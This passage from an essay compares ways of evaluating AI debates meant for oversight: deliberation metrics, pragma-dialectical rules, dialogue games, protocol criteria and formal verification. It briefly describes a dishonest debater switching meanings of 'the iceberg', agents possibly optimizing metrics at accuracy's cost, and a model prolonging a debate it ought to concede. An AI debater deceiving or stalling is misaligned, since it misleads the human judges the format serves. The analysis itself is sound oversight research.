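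| Sudden: Ana, Ben | 2, −2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Sudden: spread | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The spread never grows in either debate, so V is 0. In the gradual one, the largest fall is 0.5 out of a total of 2, so balance is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. In the sudden one, the largest fall is 1.5, so balance is 0.25. The positions move four points in total in each debate, so if q is always 0.8, engagement is 4 × 0.8/8 = 0.4 in both. Influence asymmetry is 0 in the gradual debate, where each debater moves the other twice, and 1 in the sudden one, where only Ben moves.

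The gradual debate therefore looks much healthier by this measure, but balance ignores the quality of the reasoning. Ana and Ben take turns giving up one point each and meet exactly in the middle, as they would if they were tacitly trading concessions. In the sudden debate, balance can't distinguish Ben giving in to pressure from Ana showing him a flood map that answered his main objection.

The formula for balance also gives odd results at the extremes. If no agent ever changes position, the spread never falls and balance is a perfect 1. If all the agents agree in the second round, the debate stops there, T − 2 is zero and balance is undefined, although this is the clearest case of sudden agreement. Pitre and colleagues' software may handle these cases differently, since balance fell by 22% when they told agents never to change position.

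### How well the measures worked

Pitre and colleagues first planted faults in debates to test whether their measures would detect them. Telling agents never to change position lowered the engagement score by 81%, and telling them to ignore each other lowered the responsiveness score by 79%. Early agreement lowered the balance score by 76%, and dominance by one agent lowered the score for evenly shared influence by 83%. These tests show that each measure detects the fault it was designed for, but not that a high score means a good debate.

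Three annotators then read each of 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 on politics, and chose the debate with the better deliberation in each pair. The average of the four measures matched the majority's choice 70% to 75% of the time, depending on the models and the topic. For city-planning debates between GPT-4o agents, the figure was 75%, compared with 63% for a language model acting as judge, 57% for whether the agents reached consensus and 52% for debate length.

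This agreement is partly built into the study, because Pitre and colleagues told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which is close to a description of the measures. The sample is also small, at 60 pairs, so the 12-point lead over the AI judge comes to about seven pairs.

The test against correct answers matters more for oversight. Agents with complementary roles, such as sceptic and verifier, discussed 100 questions from MMLU-Pro. The average of the four measures correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for an AI judge's score and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When most agents began with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one in 74% of the high-scoring debates and 40% of the low-scoring ones.

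Nobody has comparable evidence for a dialogue-game score. Still, a group that starts out wrong can rarely end up right unless some agents change their answers, and the engagement measure rewards those changes. A stricter test would compare debates in which the same number of agents changed their answers. The model that scores the reasoning may also give arguments higher marks because they support the right answer. Accuracy levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures, so training agents to maximize those measures could make their answers worse.

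### Movement towards the group or a claim that stands

For multiple-choice questions, an agent counts as responsive if it switches to an answer that has more support among the other agents than its old one. Many cases of what Hao and colleagues call strict conformity would therefore count as responsive, and only a low mark for reasoning would limit the credit. A dialogue game tests whether anyone has answered the agent's argument, and gives no credit for moving towards a majority.

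Suppose Ana tells two other agents that a patch fixes a crash and cites 1,000 successful test runs. They have no reply to this evidence but still say the patch doesn't work. If Ana holds her position, she adds nothing to the group's scores for engagement and responsiveness, but she is ahead under Prakken's in/out rule. If she gradually moves towards their view in well-written messages, both scores rise, even though she has given up a claim that nobody refuted.

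Debaters in the 2018 design have to defend the answers they gave at the start, so their positions don't change. Their engagement and responsiveness scores are therefore zero however well they argue, and influence asymmetry can't be calculated because neither debater earns any credit. An evaluator could instead track the judge's opinion after each speech, but that new measure would need its own tests.

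Equal influence is also the wrong aim for adversarial oversight, where the debater with the right answer should prevail. Pitre and colleagues designed the measures for groups in which each agent has something distinct to contribute, and they say that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer.

Pitre and colleagues' measures suit joint decisions better than a persuasion game does. If three neighbourhoods agree to share the cost of a sea wall, a rule that accepts concessions only after arguments would wrongly count their compromise as an error. A plan that one neighbourhood forces on the others is unfair even if nobody refutes the case for it. But the neighbourhoods also need to know how high the water is likely to rise, which they can't learn from bargaining or equal influence. An evaluator could use a dialogue game for the factual questions and the deliberative measures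 for the decision about who pays.

### The rules of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialectics is a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing in the Netherlands in the late 1970s. It describes an ideal called a critical discussion, in which a protagonist defends a standpoint and an antagonist tests it. The discussion has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties establish what they disagree about. In the opening stage, they agree on roles, rules and shared premises. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist gives reasons and the antagonist questions them. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence succeeded.

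Van Eemeren and Garssen's *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* sets out ten rules for such a discussion. The last column of the table suggests what an evaluator of AI debates would need in order to check each rule.

| Rule | What it forbids | What an evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | preventing the other side from stating or doubting a standpoint | a reader who can recognize threats and personal attacks |
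| Burden of proof | refusing to defend one's standpoint when asked | a record of challenges and replies |
| Standpoint | attacking something the other side never said | a record of each side's claims |
| Relevance | defending a standpoint with reasons that don't bear on it | a judgement about each reason |
| Unexpressed premise | inventing the other side's hidden premises or disowning one's own | a reconstruction of what each argument leaves unsaid |
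| Starting point | misrepresenting what the parties have agreed on | a list of agreed premises |
| Validity | presenting invalid reasoning as logically conclusive | a check of the logic |
| Argument scheme | relying on an unsuitable or badly applied type of argument | critical questions for each type |
| Concluding | keeping a standpoint after its defence fails, or keeping doubts after it succeeds | a decision about whether the defence succeeded |
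| Usage | using unclear or ambiguous language, or deliberately misreading the other side | a way to ask speakers what they mean |

A commitment store would help most with the rules on burden of proof, standpoints and starting points. Several other rules cover failures that a commitment store misses. The relevance rule excludes "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round", which Prakken's test of relevance allows. The usage rule covers what happened in the 2019 debate, where a dishonest debater kept switching between two meanings of "the iceberg".

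Critical questions are a way to check an argument that isn't logically conclusive. In one of van Eemeren and Garssen's examples, someone argues that a restaurant is very expensive because it has three Michelin stars. The argument treats the stars as a sign of high prices, so the critic should ask whether three-star restaurants are always expensive.

Unlike Pitre and colleagues' measures, the concluding rule in pragma-dialectics requires people to change their position when an argument succeeds or fails, and gives them no credit for changing it otherwise. Van Eemeren and Garssen also say that failing to defend a claim doesn't prove its opposite. For example, failing to prove that a drug is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless. This supports giving AI judges the option of ruling "not proved".

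Van Eemeren and Garssen call the rules heuristic, meaning that they guide judgement but don't guarantee a result as a program would. Two readers could therefore disagree about whether a debater broke a rule.

### From rules to a game

Visser (2016) turned the argumentation stage into a dialogue game in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*, working from a more technical list of fifteen rules. In the basic version, the protagonist defends a standpoint with a single argument, and both players begin with a list of agreed facts. The antagonist can doubt the reason or the step from the reason to the standpoint. The protagonist responds by asking the players to check whether the reason is among the agreed facts, or whether the step is valid in propositional logic, depending on which was doubted.

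In Visser's example, the protagonist argues "I will be late" from "the train is delayed". The antagonist doubts the delay, but the players find it on the list. The antagonist then doubts that the delay means the protagonist will be late. This step would fail a check, because being late doesn't follow from the delay by logic alone. The protagonist withdraws the argument and loses.

These checks solve a problem with PERSUASIO, where a debater who never concedes can't lose. In Visser's game, if a reason or step fails its check and the antagonist claims a successful attack, the protagonist's only legal move is to withdraw the argument. If the reason and the step both pass, the antagonist must accept. Players can't repeat a move, so the game always ends.

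However, the game doesn't prevent collapse, since an antagonist may accept an argument immediately and a protagonist may withdraw one as soon as the antagonist doubts it. Withdrawal also has the odd effect of removing the train's delay from the protagonist's commitment store, although both players agreed on it at the start and it remains in the antagonist's store.

The checks work only because the game has a list of agreed facts and a logic that settles every inference. In most AI debates, the important facts are in dispute. The full theory lets the parties agree on a method for checking a fact, such as looking it up, or hold a smaller discussion about it. Visser acknowledges in *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014) that playing the basic game has little value, and presents it as a foundation for richer games. Later versions in the thesis allow chains of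 reasons and several independent arguments. These are still only written rules, which Visser intends as groundwork for software that helps people analyse arguments.

### Judging the rules themselves

A debate can also go badly because its rules are bad. McBurney and Parsons, in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, propose thirteen criteria for the rules of dialogues between software agents:

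- The rules should serve a stated purpose and let participants pursue their own purposes within it.
- Any qualified agent should be able to take part. Participants should know the rules in advance, and the rules should treat them equally or state any differences openly.
- The rules should follow a specific theory of argument, depend only on what participants say, and let them change their minds and retract commitments.
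- The rules should help the dialogue reach a resolution, avoid deadlocks and endless loops, and discourage disruption.
- The rules should be simple and require as little computation as possible.

McBurney and Parsons deliberately don't require participants to be rational, partly because a clever enough agent can always fake a mental state.

In 2002, McBurney, Parsons and Michael Wooldridge applied the thirteen criteria to several dialogue games and to a standard language for messages between software agents. McBurney and Parsons later reported that the games and the language all fell short to some degree.

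Forms of AI debate also differ on these criteria. The 2018 design does well on simplicity but badly on letting participants change their minds, and PERSUASIO does badly on reaching a resolution. Prover-estimator debate treats its two debaters differently, but it satisfies the fairness criterion because the difference is explicit. It can, however, require a lot of computation.

An overseer could use these criteria to choose a format before running any debates, but not to judge whether a particular debate went well. The criteria also don't include a way for designers to test whether the rules achieve their purpose. If the purpose is to help a judge find the truth, testing the rules still requires experiments.

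### Formal rules around language models

Language models can write the natural replies that earlier dialogue game software couldn't, but unlike that software, they don't reliably follow the game's rules. In *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*, Snaith and Wells (2024) combine the two in a software library called PrEFACE, which builds on the language that Wells and Reed designed for describing dialogue games.

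The rules first determine which types of move are legal. For each legal type, a software agent sends PrEFACE the topic, the agent's stance, the relevant earlier moves, any useful knowledge and a sentence to complete. In Snaith and Wells's example, the sentence is "We should take climate change seriously because …", and the language model supplies the reason "Ignoring it would have devastating consequences". The agent then chooses one of the completed moves.

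This ensures that a reply has the right form, but the model could complete the sentence with a reason that is false or has nothing to do with the climate. Snaith and Wells leave checking the model's response to future work and say it is still unclear what a check would involve. They also suggest that an agent that has used up its knowledge but isn't ready to concede could use the model to find something useful to say. In oversight, this could prolong a debate that the agent ought to concede. Snaith and Wells describe the software and work through an example, but report no experiment on whether it improves arguments.

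Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, concentrate on checking what a model says. They propose a verification agent that either questions the model or observes its conversation with a person. The agent translates each of the model's arguments into a logical rule and combines three sets of statements: Σ_P, the rules of the dialogue; Σ_D, what the participants have asserted; and Σ_V, the properties the model should have. The model passes if these don't imply a contradiction, written ⊥:

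Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥

For example, suppose a customer-service model outputs the statement that anyone who gives the right date of birth has proved their identity, and later outputs the statement that anyone who has proved their identity may reset the password. Each statement may look acceptable, but together they let a stranger who knows a customer's date of birth take over the account. If one of the required properties is that a date of birth must never be enough for a reset, the statements fail the check.

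A failed check doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have broken a rule of the dialogue, contradicted itself or lacked a required property, or the designers may have specified the property badly. The proposal also allows only three types of move: opening a topic, asserting an argument and closing the dialogue. A model can't retract a statement, so if it corrects a mistake, both statements stay in Σ_D and it may fail the check for being honest. Adding a dialogue game's retractions and commitment stores would fix this.

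Nieves and colleagues present a research agenda with a small abstract example. They haven't built the verification agent or tested it on a real model. The first open problem they list is reliably translating a model's messy language into formal statements. Difficulty with this translation also caused many of PERSUASIO's errors.

### What each standard needs and misses

PrEFACE is a tool for producing moves, so the table leaves it out. None of the standards in the table reliably detects a false premise that everyone in the debate accepts.

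| Standard | What it needs as input | Failures it can detect | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue game with commitment stores and the in/out rule | every sentence labelled as a move and matched to the move it answers | unanswered challenges, concessions without grounds, explicit contradictions | irrelevant reasons that nobody attacks, shifts in meaning, invented reasons for giving in |
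| Pitre and colleagues' measures | each agent's position in every round and a score for its reasoning | refusal to move, domination by one agent, sudden agreement | gradual trades, wrongly abandoning a sound claim, most failures in debates with fixed sides |
| Pragma-dialectical rules | a skilled reader, the agreed premises and a reconstruction of unstated ones | straw men, evasion of the burden of proof, irrelevance, ambiguity | violations that the reader overlooks, such as a subtle error in a technical argument |
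| McBurney and Parsons's criteria | the rules of the debate, before anyone argues | deadlocks, endless repetition, undeclared advantages for one side | bad arguments in a particular debate |
| Formal dialogue verification | assertions translated into logic and a list of required properties | contradictions, forbidden conclusions that follow from several statements together | consistent falsehoods, concessions without grounds |
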